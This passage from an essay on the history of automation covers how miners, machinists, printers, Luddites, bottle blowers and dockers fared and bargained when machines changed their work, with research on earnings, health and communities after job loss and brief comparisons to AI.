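Similar problems arose elsewhere. In 1953, weavers at a mill in Ahmedabad, India, devised their own system of group working. It spread through the company, but other mill owners did not copy it. The head of the textile union later told Trist that the owners hadn't wanted to share power. In the 1970s, an American coal mine tried a self-governing section, with good results for output and safety. When the mine set up a second one, some inexperienced recruits joined it and received the top rate of pay. Miners outside the experiment resented this,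 and the dispute split the union.

Few pits adopted formal composite working, but British miners kept much of their informal control over their work. In the 1920s, Goodrich quoted an American mine superintendent who expected factory-style discipline to follow as soon as a machine could both cut and load coal along a longwall face. Such machines were widespread in Britain by the 1960s, but Tomaney finds that miners continued to regulate their own work, probably to an unprecedented degree. Allsop and Wray (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry*, also conclude that group autonomy survived repeated changes to pay and technology, until managers introduced full automation together with surveillance.

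This contradicts the Tavistock research less than it may seem to. A manager can divide a job into narrow tasks and still be unable to control how fast men do them, especially in a dark tunnel a long way from his office. Braverman expected managers to gain control as they broke up the craft, but in British mining they broke up the hewer's job several decades before they had much control over the pace of work.

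### Two ways to automate a lathe

The Durham miners reorganised their work around a machine that already existed. Sometimes people can also choose which machine to build. The best-known example comes from *Forces of Production* (1984), in which the American historian David Noble examines the automation of machine tools such as lathes and milling machines after the Second World War.

General Electric and a few other firms developed a method called record-playback. A skilled machinist made the first part in the usual way while the machine recorded its own movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape produced more parts like it. Numerical control, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with money from the US Air Force, did not need a machinist to make the first part. A programmer worked out the path of the cutting tool from a drawing and put it on tape as a series of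 numbers.

Both methods let a machine run with little help, but record-playback still depended on a machinist's judgement about speeds and cuts, while numerical control moved those decisions to an office. Noble argued that numerical control won in large part because managers and the military wanted more control over the shop floor, and that record-playback never got a fair trial.

Numerical control also had technical advantages. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces, some of which a machinist could not cut by hand for a machine to copy. Changing the design meant changing some numbers, whereas a recording might have to be made again from the start. Noble replied that most machine shops made simpler parts and did not need such an expensive system. The question is hard to settle because Air Force spending supported numerical control through its early years without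 a proper test against the alternative on cost. Noble's evidence shows that many managers wanted control, but it does not show that numerical control would have lost if they hadn't.

Numerical control left some room for choice. Programs often needed correcting once the machine began to cut metal, and the operator was usually the first to notice. In many American shops, managers did not allow operators to change the program. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, Noble found operators who routinely edited programs. The Norwegian operators kept more of the machinist's craft than the Americans did, although the technology was much the same.

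### From touching pulp to reading a screen

The argument in these machine shops was about who should make the decisions, but in chemical works, power stations and paper mills, automation also changed what workers needed to know. Tavistock researchers who studied chemical plants and power stations around 1960 found that operators spent their time monitoring and adjusting. They needed to understand and interpret a process more than they needed strength or dexterity, and Trist described each of them as having become "a manager of a work system".

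The American social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff saw workers go through this change in pulp mills in the early 1980s and described it in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators used to walk around the plant and judge the pulp by its feel, smell and colour. They could tell from the sound of a machine whether it was running properly. After the mills installed computer controls, they sat in a control room and watched numbers on a screen. Many said they felt cut off from the process and did not trust the readings until they had gone to look for themselves.

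Zuboff called the old ability "action-centred" skill because it depended on physical presence and was hard to put into words. The new work required "intellective" skill. Operators had to work out from several readings what was happening inside a closed vessel, and predict the effect of changing one of them. This was difficult, so computers had not simply deskilled the job. But the operators' years of experience were worth less than before, and some struggled to learn the new way of working.

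Whether they learned it depended partly on their managers. Zuboff distinguished between using computers to "automate", or take decisions away from people, and to "informate", or use the information computers produce to help people understand the work better. At a mill she called Tiger Creek, operators got a system that showed them the cost of materials and energy as they used them. The operators found ways to save money, which had previously been the managers' job, and some managers became uneasy about what would be left for them to do, much as the deputies in Durham had.

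Zuboff relied on interviews and observation at a small number of workplaces, so her research can't show how often companies chose one approach over the other. She also studied the mills during the changeover, when most operators still remembered the older process and could picture the pulp a number stood for. Someone who started later would have to learn what the numbers meant without having handled the pulp, as a new programmer may now have to judge code without having written much.

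## What losing the work did to people and places

A miner whose pit closed usually lost his wages, his trade and many of his neighbours within a few years, so it is hard to say which loss harmed him most. It is easier to see what each loss was like from workers who lost only one of these. The operators in Zuboff's pulp mills, for example, kept their jobs and their pay, but much of what they knew lost its value.

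### Compositors on full pay

New York's newspaper compositors kept their income when they lost their craft. Until the 1970s they typed at linotype machines that cast each line of type from molten lead. Then computers took over the typesetting, and much of the work that remained was cutting up printed columns and pasting them on to a page. In 1974 they accepted a contract that let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate fully in return for guaranteed jobs for life. The vote was 1,009 to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*.

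Hochwald interviewed 35 of these printers in the early 1980s (*Cold Type*, 1988). Their average age was 62. Eighteen could already have retired, but they earned about twice what their pensions would have paid. When she asked what affected them most deeply, they first mentioned uncertainty about their jobs, even though their contract guaranteed those jobs. The oldest, who was 84 and had started out on the railways, said of the firemen on steam engines, "Their jobs were gone, and so were they." The men were less nostalgic for their craft than Hochwald, an anthropologist who had read Braverman, had expected. They missed using their old skills, but they were also proud of having mastered the new equipment.

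Boredom was a more everyday complaint. One composing room foreman said he had cut the work on each page from 26 hours to 22 by laying off substitutes, and computers then cut it to about eight. Each composing room still had between 350 and 500 printers. Some men took turns clocking in and going home, and colleagues clocked them out at the end of the shift. Those who stayed argued over small things. One man came back from sick leave to find someone else in his usual place, and they quarreled until other printers had to separate them. Hochwald concluded that having so little to do was a bigger break with the past than losing the craft itself.

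The printers also felt a loss of status, largely because their new work looked like a secretary's. Typists had taught them to use the new keyboards, and one printer said scornfully that any high school girl could do his job. Their union had spent a century keeping the composing room almost entirely male, so secretarial work seemed unskilled to them almost by definition. Their pride also suffered when management stopped them from correcting errors as they worked, except in classified advertisements and obituaries. They had to let other mistakes go into the paper, including a reporter's "champaign" for the drink.

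In a 1981 interview published by History Matters as *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, Helen Zalph, a printer at the *Daily News*, said she could stand at one end of the old shop and see everyone at work. After automation, the printers worked in small separate rooms and no longer felt like one group. She called the job guarantee "kind of a miracle", but she thought that letting the computer choose typefaces and sizes had largely destroyed the pride in the craft. Some programmers who now use coding agents describe a similar loss, though their salaries haven't changed.

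Other printers liked the change. A man with 48 years in the composing room ran a machine for graphics and page layout, and he preferred it to the linotype because it was cleaner and kept changing. He had wanted to find out whether he could adapt. Several enjoyed wearing ordinary clothes to work, now that they no longer had to worry about flying sparks and solvents. The machinists who had maintained the linotypes did well too, because they learned to service equipment that many other offices used. On the last night of hot metal at the *Times*, in 1978, Schlesinger and Weiss, in *Farewell ETAOIN SHRDLU*, filmed workers who were for the new technology and workers who were against it. One typesetter retired that night rather than learn it. (The film's title comes from the first two columns of keys on a linotype.)

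The sociologist Cynthia Cockburn studied compositors at four newspaper companies in London between mid-1979 and the end of 1981 for her book *Brothers* (1983). She paid much more attention to masculinity than Hochwald did. In the closing chapter, published in Portuguese in *Os homens e a geração de mudanças* (Cockburn 1998), she gives composite examples drawn from real cases. One compositor, who has always looked down on less skilled men in other unions, takes a temporary job as a milkman during the dispute over the new technology and finds it degrading. He then returns to a job that other people regard as less skilled, and realises that he despises men who are now much like himself. He can become bitter, persuade himself that computers carry their own prestige, or decide that skilled and unskilled men are brothers. Another compositor wants equal pay for his own wife but supports his union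 when it resists equal pay for women at his newspaper.

Because these are composites, they can't show how many men felt this way. But the link between skill and manhood also appeared outside London newspapers. Stein (2016), in *Masculinity and Material Culture in Technological Transitions*, describes manual skill as a strong marker of identity and status among the men who ran letterpress printing machines.

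Scholars have long disagreed about how much the craft itself mattered to printers. In the 1960s the sociologist Robert Blauner described them as industrial workers who still found meaning in their work because they were craftsmen. Gregory Giebel replied in 1979 that their satisfaction came from good pay and conditions, and Hochwald thought her interviews supported Giebel. The interviews do suggest that security mattered more than the craft to the men she spoke to. But most of them were near the end of their careers, and a 35-year-old compositor facing decades of pasting up might have answered differently.

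### What a layoff does to earnings

The compositors had an unusually good contract. Most research on the effects of losing a job covers mass layoffs from any cause, including recessions, imports and bad management. It therefore shows what displacement can do to people, but not how often automation causes it.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) set the pattern for this research in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, using Pennsylvania's administrative records for 1974 to 1986. They studied people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and left it in the 1980s, when its workforce had shrunk by 30 per cent or more from its peak. They compared these people's earnings with those of similar long-serving workers who had kept their jobs. The comparison matters because laid-off workers lose the pay rises they would have had as well as their old wages.

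The displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before the layoff, as struggling firms cut hours and overtime. They dropped sharply when the job ended and then only partly recovered. Five or six years later, the workers were still earning about 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Losses differed only modestly by age and sex, and even people who found work at similar firms lost a good deal.

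The study left out anyone with no recorded earnings in Pennsylvania for a whole calendar year. That removed people who never worked again, whose losses were the worst, but also some who may have done well in other states. Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, with its steel industry collapsing, was also a particularly bad place to lose a job. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national records and found that men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6 per cent eventually lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8 per cent.

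Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) studied records of pay and hours from Washington State in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*. They found that more than half of the fall in displaced workers' wages came from losing a job that had suited that particular worker unusually well. A popular theory had attributed the losses to workers leaving generous employers for ordinary ones, but about 70 per cent of the displaced workers moved to employers that generally paid as well as the old one or better, and they still took substantial cuts in hourly pay.

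In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used online job advertisements to measure how far the skills employers wanted in each occupation had changed, and attributed 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to these changes. A bookkeeper who loses a job in an office that never modernised, for example, may lack the skills that other offices now require. Workers without the new skills could not return to their old occupation, so they moved to lower-paid ones where their existing skills were still useful.

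However, firms that automate do not usually lay off many workers at once. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen and three colleagues found that Dutch workers already employed at a firm when it automated lost a total of about 9 per cent of one year's earnings over the next five years, mainly because some left and spent time out of work. That is a small fraction of the losses in the layoff studies, but it is an average that includes everyone who stayed, so the few who left may have lost far more.

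Some older workers stopped working altogether. After 1984, limited computer skills raised older workers' retirement rate by more than one percentage point a year in jobs that adopted computers, according to research by Péter Hudomiet and Robert Willis summarised by the World Economic Forum (2021). This effect began to shrink after 2000 and had disappeared by the mid-2010s. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Older Workers Ride Out Computer Age*, computers affected workers over 55 about as much as the labour force overall. Both findings can be true because the first study compared older workers with one another, while the second compared them with the whole labour force. Older workers who could use computers were probably at no more risk than younger workers who could.

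### What it does to health

In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter matched the Pennsylvania records to deaths between 1980 and 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after a layoff was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. If four men in a thousand would normally have died that year, this means two to four extra deaths. The effect faded quickly at first, but twenty years later their annual risk of death was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If that continued for the rest of his life, a man laid off at 40 would lose a year to eighteen months of life expectancy.

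Firms might lay off sick workers first, which would make layoffs look deadlier than they are, but the study found little sign that this explained the result. It also found that mortality rose most among men whose earnings fell most. If lost income was the main reason, the compositors' guarantee may have protected their health. But the study had no group of men who lost their craft and kept full pay, so it can't separate the effect of losing income from that of losing a role.

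Research from Sweden supports the short-term finding but not the long-term one. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) followed workers whose workplaces closed in 1987 or 1988. Closures are a cleaner test of the effect of job loss because they remove healthy and unhealthy workers alike. Men's mortality was 44 per cent higher over the four years after a closure, and deaths from suicide and alcohol roughly doubled among both men and women. The study found no effect on men's mortality after that, and none on women's overall mortality at any stage. Sweden's strong economy in the late 1980s or its generous benefits and public health care could explain why the harm didn't last.

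### A town built for steam engines

The loss of a town's main employer also affects people who never worked for it. Fred Cottrell described such a case in *Death by Dieselization* (1951), a study of Caliente, his name for a railway town in the American desert.

Caliente existed because steam locomotives needed frequent servicing, and the railway had to do it somewhere along that stretch of line, however remote. Diesel engines could go much further between stops. Once the railway adopted them, trains still ran through Caliente but had little reason to stop there. Cottrell's case is useful because the railway was doing well. It cut the work in Caliente because it had found a cheaper way to run its trains.

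Cottrell then worked out who lost from the switch to diesel. The railway lost some buildings and equipment, but the savings from diesel more than made up for this. Train crews with enough seniority could transfer, though they had to leave their homes. Workers in the repair shops were in a worse position because their seniority often counted only locally, so a man with decades of service might have to start again at the bottom. Shopkeepers lost their customers, and homeowners had houses that nobody wanted to buy.

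He noticed that the losses were greatest for people who had done what their neighbours admired, such as buying a house, staying with one employer, and helping to pay for the town's hospital and water system. A drifter who rented a room and saved nothing could leave on the next train. Residents who had always spoken well of progress began to ask why they should bear the losses it caused, and looked to unions and the law for help.

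Cottrell wrote while the change was still happening, so he could describe what people stood to lose but not how they were living ten years later. Caliente was also an extreme case because it had one employer and was surrounded by desert.

### The coalfields after closure

The coalfields lost jobs to machines as well as to falling demand, and American figures from the 1950s show roughly how much each contributed. According to official statistics, the number of bituminous coal miners fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960, while output fell from 516 million short tons to 416 million. If each miner had kept producing the same amount, the fall in output would have eliminated about 81,000 jobs. The other 166,000 or so, two-thirds of the jobs lost, disappeared because each remaining miner produced more.

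This sum probably overstates the harm done by machines, because without them coal would have been more expensive and mines might have lost even more customers. Railways burned about 60 million tons of coal in 1950 and almost none by 1960, so the diesel engines that bypassed Caliente also took work from miners. West Virginia's population fell by 7 per cent during the decade while the country's grew by more than 18 per cent, so a place can lose people even though its main industry survives.

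British pits closed in the 1980s and 1990s mostly because of lost markets and government policy. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) compared displaced miners with similar workers in other industries. A year after losing their jobs, the miners' hourly wages were about 40 per cent lower. Their total earnings were 80 to 90 per cent lower, since many had no work at all, and were still well below normal fifteen years later. The miners lost between four and six years' pay in total, considerably more than workers lost in most studies of mass layoffs. Many had redundancy payments to offset this loss.

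The decline of American coal in the 2010s, when power stations switched to cheap natural gas, looks milder than Britain's. Colmer, Krause and colleagues (2024) found in *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* that the coal workers most exposed to it lost about 1.6 years' pay between 2012 and 2019. Part of the difference is that the American study included people who kept their jobs. Moving away did little to reduce the losses, which casts doubt on the common advice that miners should go where the work is.

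Official unemployment figures understated the effect of job losses in British mining areas. *Labour Market Adjustment in Areas of Chronic Industrial Decline* (Beatty and Fothergill, 1996) compared the 1981 and 1991 censuses and found that recorded unemployment had hardly risen, because so many men had stopped looking for work, often by claiming sickness benefits. Some of these men could have worked if there had been jobs nearby. *Resource Shocks, Employment, and Gender* (Aragón, Rud and Toews, 2018) found that some of the job loss fell on women, although hardly any had worked underground. After mines closed, men moved into local factory jobs, and the number of women in those jobs fell.

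A generation later the coalfields still had fewer jobs and worse health than the rest of the country. *The State of the Coalfields* (Foden, Fothergill and Gore, 2014) reported 50 jobs for every 100 residents of working age, against 67 nationally. In the 2011 census, 11.7 per cent of coalfield residents had a health problem that limited their daily activities a lot, compared with 8.6 per cent across Britain. The pit closures can't have caused all of this. Decades of coal dust had damaged many miners' lungs, and healthier and younger people were more likely to leave. The shortage of local jobs also matters less to people who can commute to a nearby city.

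Shops and builders near a mine depend on miners' wages. Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2005) measured this effect for four states in and around Appalachia in *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust*. Local trades such as construction, shops and services gained fewer than two jobs for every ten new coal jobs in the 1970s boom, but lost about three and a half for every ten coal jobs lost in the 1980s.

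### Could AI create another Youngstown?

Jick and Usher (November 2026) warn in *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio* that AI could do to other communities what the loss of steel did to Youngstown. They call the city a symbol of what can happen when the country "stands idly by" while markets force abrupt change on a place. Its decline is usually dated from September 1977, when Youngstown Sheet and Tube announced that it would close most of a mill employing about 5,000 people. Other mills followed within a few years. Linkon and Russo report in *Recalibrating Expectations* that the metropolitan area lost about 20 per cent of its population between 1980 and 2020. The city itself lost nearly half, partly because people moved to the suburbs.

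Youngstown's steelworkers lost their jobs because their mills were old, had received too little investment, and faced imports and more modern competitors, not because their work was automated. Youngstown is therefore a comparison for what happens to a place when well-paid work disappears quickly, whatever the reason.

Most programmers, accountants and lawyers work in large cities with many kinds of employer, not in one-industry towns, so losing their jobs might do less damage to the places where they live. Even so, Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University told Fortune (2026) that he expects the losses to be heavily concentrated on the coasts and in "knowledge belts" around universities. Fortune compares this with the period when American firms moved manufacturing to China, and unemployment in cities like Detroit stayed high even when the national rate was fairly low.

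But an occupation can be concentrated in a few cities without any of those cities depending on it. The damage to a city depends on the share of its jobs that would go, and how many others would go with them. Suppose that one job in ten is in software and that AI removes half of these. The city would directly lose 5 per cent of its jobs. If each lost software job took as many local jobs with it as a lost coal job did in Appalachia, the total would be just under 7 per cent, comparable to a bad recession. However, the economist Enrico Moretti estimated in *The New Geography of Jobs* (2012) that each high-technology job supports about five others locally, because the pay is high and much of it is spent on local services. If the effect were as large in reverse, the city would lose 30 per cent of its jobs.

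The larger figure is a worst case. Moretti's estimate describes how cities grow over many years, and restaurants and schools don't all close when some of their customers earn less. A software company that replaces half its programmers still has sales, unlike a steel mill that has shut. Its owners and remaining staff may spend more, although the owners may live somewhere else, as the railway's owners did in Caliente. A small university town with one large software employer is at greater risk than Boston or Seattle.

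Hicks (2026), an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, thinks the effect of AI on communities is even more uncertain than its effect on workers. That seems fair, since the effect on a town depends on where the profits go and what else the town has, as well as on what the machines can do. The economist Tim Bartik argues in Econofact's *Can Distressed Places be Revived?* (2026) that helping distressed places by creating jobs there is not a zero-sum game. A new job there is more likely to go to someone who would otherwise have no work, whereas an employer in a prosperous city may hire someone away from another firm.

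### Whose memories survive

In New York, the evidence about pride and boredom comes only from the printers who stayed. Those who found early retirement attractive had taken the money and left before Hochwald arrived. They were mostly younger and keener to make a fresh start, and some used the payment to set up their own print shops. Their departure may be one reason the remaining men talked about security before craft. Hochwald notes that the decision was not only about money, and cites *Printers face automation* (Rogers and Friedman, 1980), which compares printers who retired early with those who did not.

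How printers talked about the change also depended on who they were talking to. When Hochwald visited the *Times* in July 1978, some linotypes were still running, while others stood in a walled-off area for the scrap dealer to collect. In formal interviews the printers sounded bravely optimistic. Among themselves they made uneasy jokes comparing printers to the machines, and she thought the jokes were nearer the truth. A survey that week could easily have made the change look painless.

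It is harder to tell how time changes these memories. The journalist John Fleischman found that the composing room superintendent at the *Los Angeles Times* had saved pieces of the old machinery during the changeover and rebuilt a working hot-metal shop with the original wooden floor. A display like this preserves the skill and the equipment but leaves out the heat, the lead and the night shifts, and memory may do the same. Someone who has since lost a pension or a marriage may instead blame the machine for troubles that came later. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to interview the same people before the change and again many years afterwards.

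People's memories of the old workplace also depended on how it had treated them. Many of the men told Hochwald how much they had enjoyed the free and open atmosphere of the composing room, which the women had experienced mainly as bad language. A woman she calls Trudy had learned the linotype at a vocational school and wrote to print shops using only her first initial. When employers telephoned and heard a woman's voice, they hung up. She eventually got into the union and found a job at a newspaper, but as a proofreader. She worked on a linotype there only when she could fill in on a Sunday night.

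## How workers resisted machines or bargained over them

New York's compositors could sit idle on full pay in the 1980s because of an agreement their union had negotiated in 1974. Most workers facing a machine have had less bargaining power. Some had leverage because their skills were still needed to run the machine, and others because they could shut down a newspaper or a port. The Luddites of the 1810s had no legal union and few of them could vote, so they smashed the machines with hammers.

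### What the Luddites wanted

The original Luddites were textile workers in three trades with different complaints, though "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology. They signed letters in the name of Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader. A proclamation from December 1811, now in The National Archives, threatened death to any constable whose enquiries hurt "the Cause of Ned".

The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire and nearby counties began the attacks in 1811. They objected to how some hosiers, the merchants who employed them, were using the stocking frame. They did not object to the frame itself, a hand-powered knitting machine that was more than 200 years old and earned them their living. These hosiers had knitters make wide sheets of fabric, which other workers cut into stocking shapes and sewed up. The "cut-ups" fell apart easily and damaged the trade's reputation. Hosiers were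 also hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and cutting piece rates. The knitters wanted all three practices to stop, and chose their targets accordingly. *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*, from History of Information, quotes an early account of them seeking out the frames of particular hosiers and of men who accepted the wages on offer.

The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, did want to get rid of the gig mills and shearing frames that automated the skilled part of their job. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, this machinery had existed since the mid-eighteenth century, but skilled workers and the owners of small shops had blocked it. An Act of 1552 against gig mills had helped them until Parliament repealed it in 1809. Even in this trade, people discussed compromises. In *The Making of the English Working Class*,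 E. P. Thompson mentions proposals to introduce the machines gradually, or to tax machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on men looking for work.

In 1808, handloom weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and the House of Commons refused. In 1812, crowds there attacked several mills that used power looms, although power looms were still too rare to explain much of the fall in weavers' pay. War had cut off export markets and bad harvests had raised the price of food, so some of the same crowds also rioted over bread and potatoes.

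The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters worked in scattered villages, where a strike was hard to keep up because a hosier could give the yarn to someone else. Breaking the frames kept strikebreakers from working too. This explanation fits the knitters better than the croppers, who wanted the new machines gone, not just better terms. According to *Understanding Crowd Action*, George Rudé took up Hobsbawm's phrase but put more weight on traditional ideas of fairness. Revolutionary politics may also have played a part. In an 1812 statement reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, an informer described secret oaths and a committee of Barnsley weavers, though informers had good reason to confirm magistrates' fears.

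Luddites sometimes attacked other workers. A reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest* offers £200 after masked men with pistols and hammers entered the home of George Ball, a knitter near Nottingham. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813, seventeen men were hanged after a special court at York convicted them.

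The knitters won higher rates from some hosiers in the winter of 1811–12, but the gains did not last. The Commons then passed a bill against some of the abuses in the trade, but the House of Lords rejected it. In 1814 Parliament abolished the old apprenticeship laws that many skilled workers had wanted it to enforce. The croppers delayed the machines in some places, but not for long. Thompson reports that the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817. By then, 1,170 of 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only some work.

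### How American printers got the Linotype

An operator at a Linotype keyboard could set about four times as much text in an hour as a compositor could by hand. The American printers who faced the machine in the 1890s had a legal national union, and newspaper owners feared its boycotts. In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), the economist George Barnett compared the printers' experience with that of stonecutters and glass-bottle blowers.

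In 1888, when fewer than 100 typesetting machines were running in the United States and Canada, the International Typographical Union advised its local branches to accept them and to get union members the job of running them at hand compositors' pay. The next year it ruled that only trained printers could run them. Employers would have hired other people if the union had not supplied enough operators, so branches agreed to lower pay while members learned the keyboard, and some bought or rented machines for them to practise on. The union also pressed for an eight-hour day, arguing that machine work was more tiring.

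By 1904 there were about 7,500 Linotypes in the two countries. Barnett calculated that, after allowing for night shifts and shorter hours, they could do the work of 36,000 hand compositors. Far fewer lost their jobs. In fifteen New York offices in the mid-1890s, 293 machines reduced the number of printers by 544, or fewer than two for each machine. Newspapers then used the cheaper typesetting to print more pages, and after 1897 the growth in demand more than made up for the labour the machines saved. Operators earned about 20 per cent more an hour than hand compositors had, and usually worked eight hours a day instead of ten.

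The worst years were 1894 to 1896, when a depression coincided with the rapid spread of the Linotype. Most of the printers who could not find work were older men who had spent their lives setting plain text and could not reach the speed the machine required. Some moved to small towns that did not have Linotypes yet, and others left the trade. Their union paid no unemployment benefit, but in several cities it limited members to five days' work a week so that others could work. Apprentices also lost out, because the union kept them off the machines for almost all of their training to save the places for displaced men.

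Samuel Gompers, the leader of the American Federation of Labor, thought the printers had done well because their union was strong. Barnett doubted this, because employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up, and non-union offices, which could hire anyone, also hired printers. An operator needed to know nearly everything a hand compositor knew, except where each letter lay in the type case. The machine also cost almost as much to run slowly as quickly, so employers had little to gain from a cheaper but slower operator.

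Barnett's evidence on women is weaker. About 15 per cent of American printers were women, but only 5 per cent of machine operators were. He took this to mean that employers gained nothing from cheaper labour. The gap could equally mean that a union run by men had kept most of the new jobs for men.

### Why the bottle blowers lost

The glass-bottle blowers followed much the same policy as the printers, and at first it worked. From 1898 a semi-automatic machine made jars and other wide-mouthed bottles, but it needed skilled people to feed and operate it. A rival union, the Flint Glass Workers, had already insisted that machine-made bottles should cost as much in wages as blown ones, and the machine's owner had responded by licensing it to non-union factories. The Glass Bottle Blowers accepted the machine and asked for the jobs operating it. At first these jobs paid perhaps half what the men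 had earned as blowers, but by 1905 the average machine operator earned as much as the average hand blower.

The Owens machine, which spread from 1905, was fully automatic: it sucked the right amount of glass out of the furnace, and the attendant had no influence on its speed. The Owens company put the labour cost of a gross of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, against $1.47 by hand. The union did not claim the machine jobs, because there were few of them and they paid 20 cents an hour, while a blower earned about $7 a day. Instead, the union took on fewer apprentices and tried to share out the remaining work. In 1909 it also agreed to cut hand rates for beer bottles by 20 per cent, which would have brought the $1.47 down to about $1.18. Its leaders feared that employers would otherwise stop negotiating with them at all, though they did not expect the cut to stop the machine.

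From 1907 to 1924, the number of hand blowers and semi-automatic operators fell from nearly 10,000 to about 1,500, even though the United States was using far more bottles. Their wages hardly rose, while most American wages more than doubled.

The stonecutters chose to fight planing machines, which could cut flat surfaces and mouldings on building stone. In June 1899 the Chicago union stopped every planer in the city, and machinery worth more than $100,000 stood unused until after a building strike the following year. Elsewhere, union branches limited the number of planers or refused to handle stone cut by machine in other towns. More of the cutting moved to the quarries, and Barnett estimates that about half of the country's stonecutters had left the trade by 1915. Wages held up fairly well for those who remained, because the other building unions supported them.

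| Machine | Output per worker, compared with hand work | Use for the old skill | Union policy | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 times | Nearly all of it | Claimed the machine | Few after the mid-1890s |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 times | Some | Bottle Blowers claimed it; Flint Glass Workers resisted | Few |
| Stone-planer | 8 times | Some | Resisted | About half by 1915 |
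| Owens bottle machine | Up to 18 times | None | Accepted it and cut hand rates | Most by 1924, partly to other automatic machines |

Barnett concluded that workers did best when the machine still needed their skill and each machine replaced only a few people. It also helped if lower prices brought in a lot more business, and if the machine spread slowly enough for people to move to other parts of the trade. A union could do little about these conditions, and it could protect the pay of members who kept their jobs much better than it could save jobs.

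Barnett compared only four machines, and every trade he studied had a strong union, so he couldn't show what would have happened to workers without one. He may also understate what the printers achieved. Employers needed people who could set type to run the Linotype, but they could have hired them from outside the office or made them work more than eight hours a day. The union had a good deal of influence over both hiring and hours.

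### Jobs for life in New York

By the 1970s the printers no longer had the advantage that Barnett thought had saved them. A computer could space the lines and hyphenate words, so a newspaper needed only someone who could type, and before long reporters were typing their own stories into the system. The New York printers could still stop the presses, however. Their union branch, under its president Bertram Powers, had closed the city's main newspapers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963, and had held back most computer typesetting since.

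The 1974 agreement ended that power in exchange for lifetime job guarantees for roughly 1,800 printers at the *Times* and the *Daily News*. The contract lasted eleven years, but the job guarantee was meant to continue after it expired.

The papers did not replace printers who retired, however, so the jobs would not pass to a new generation and the union shrank with each retirement. The same thing was happening in composing rooms across the country, and in 1986 the members of the International Typographical Union, which dated from 1852, voted to join the Communications Workers of America. The lifetime job guarantee also depended on the employer. After the owner of the *Daily News* went bankrupt, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that it could cancel its contract with the printers, because the paper's buyer would not take on the jobs. The printers still working there lost their guarantee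 after eighteen years.

### Coal miners and dockers sell their consent

Coal miners made a similar exchange on a much larger scale. In the late 1940s the United Mine Workers repeatedly stopped most of the coal supply in the United States. But its president, John L. Lewis, had argued since the 1920s that the industry had too many miners, and that a smaller number on good wages would be better off. In March 1950 he signed an agreement with the mine owners that raised the basic wage to $14.75 a day and the royalty they paid into the union's welfare and retirement fund to 30 cents per ton of coal. The royalty rose to 40 cents in 1952. In return, Lewis accepted mechanisation and largely gave up national strikes.

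Because the royalty was charged on coal rather than wages, the union could lose most of its working members without its fund losing income. A mine that replaced half its men with machines still paid the same amount for the same tonnage. If the fund had collected 30 cents on every ton mined in 1950, it would have received about $155 million, or some $370 for each working miner. On the same assumption, the 40-cent royalty would have brought in about $166 million in 1960. By then the industry had lost about 60 per cent of its miners, so this would have come to nearly $1,000 for each one left.

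For a while the royalty paid for pensions and some of the best medical care the coalfields had ever had, including ten new hospitals in Appalachia. But non-union mines paid no royalty, and coal sales were falling. In 1960 the fund withdrew medical cover from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and soon afterwards it cut pensions. Some men therefore lost their jobs to machines the union had accepted in exchange for benefits, and then lost the benefits too. Black miners were especially likely to lose both, because many were hand loaders, whose jobs the loading machines replaced first. When the fund announced in 1962 that it would close several of its hospitals, unemployed miners in eastern Kentucky formed roving pickets and went from mine to mine shutting them down. A court later found that the fund's trustees had for years kept large sums in a union-owned bank without earning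 interest.

Longshoremen on the West Coast protected their jobs as well as their benefits. Their union, led by Harry Bridges, used its hiring halls to control who worked on the docks, and its rules limited the weight of each load and set the size of work gangs. The union gave up many of these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960. In return, employers agreed to pay $29 million over five and a half years. They promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman because of new methods, and guaranteed these men a minimum weekly income if machines left them short of work. A man with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with an extra $7,920. Trade grew quickly in the 1960s, so employers hardly had to use the income guarantee.

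The agreement covered only the "A men", who had full registration. It left out the lower-ranked "B men", who did much of the heaviest work but had no vote in the union, and the casual workers who came in on busy days. Employers had promised these men nothing, so any shortage of work could fall on them. In 1963 the union and the employers jointly removed 82 B men in San Francisco from the register, mostly for alleged breaches of the rules, and several of them fought the decision in court for years without success.

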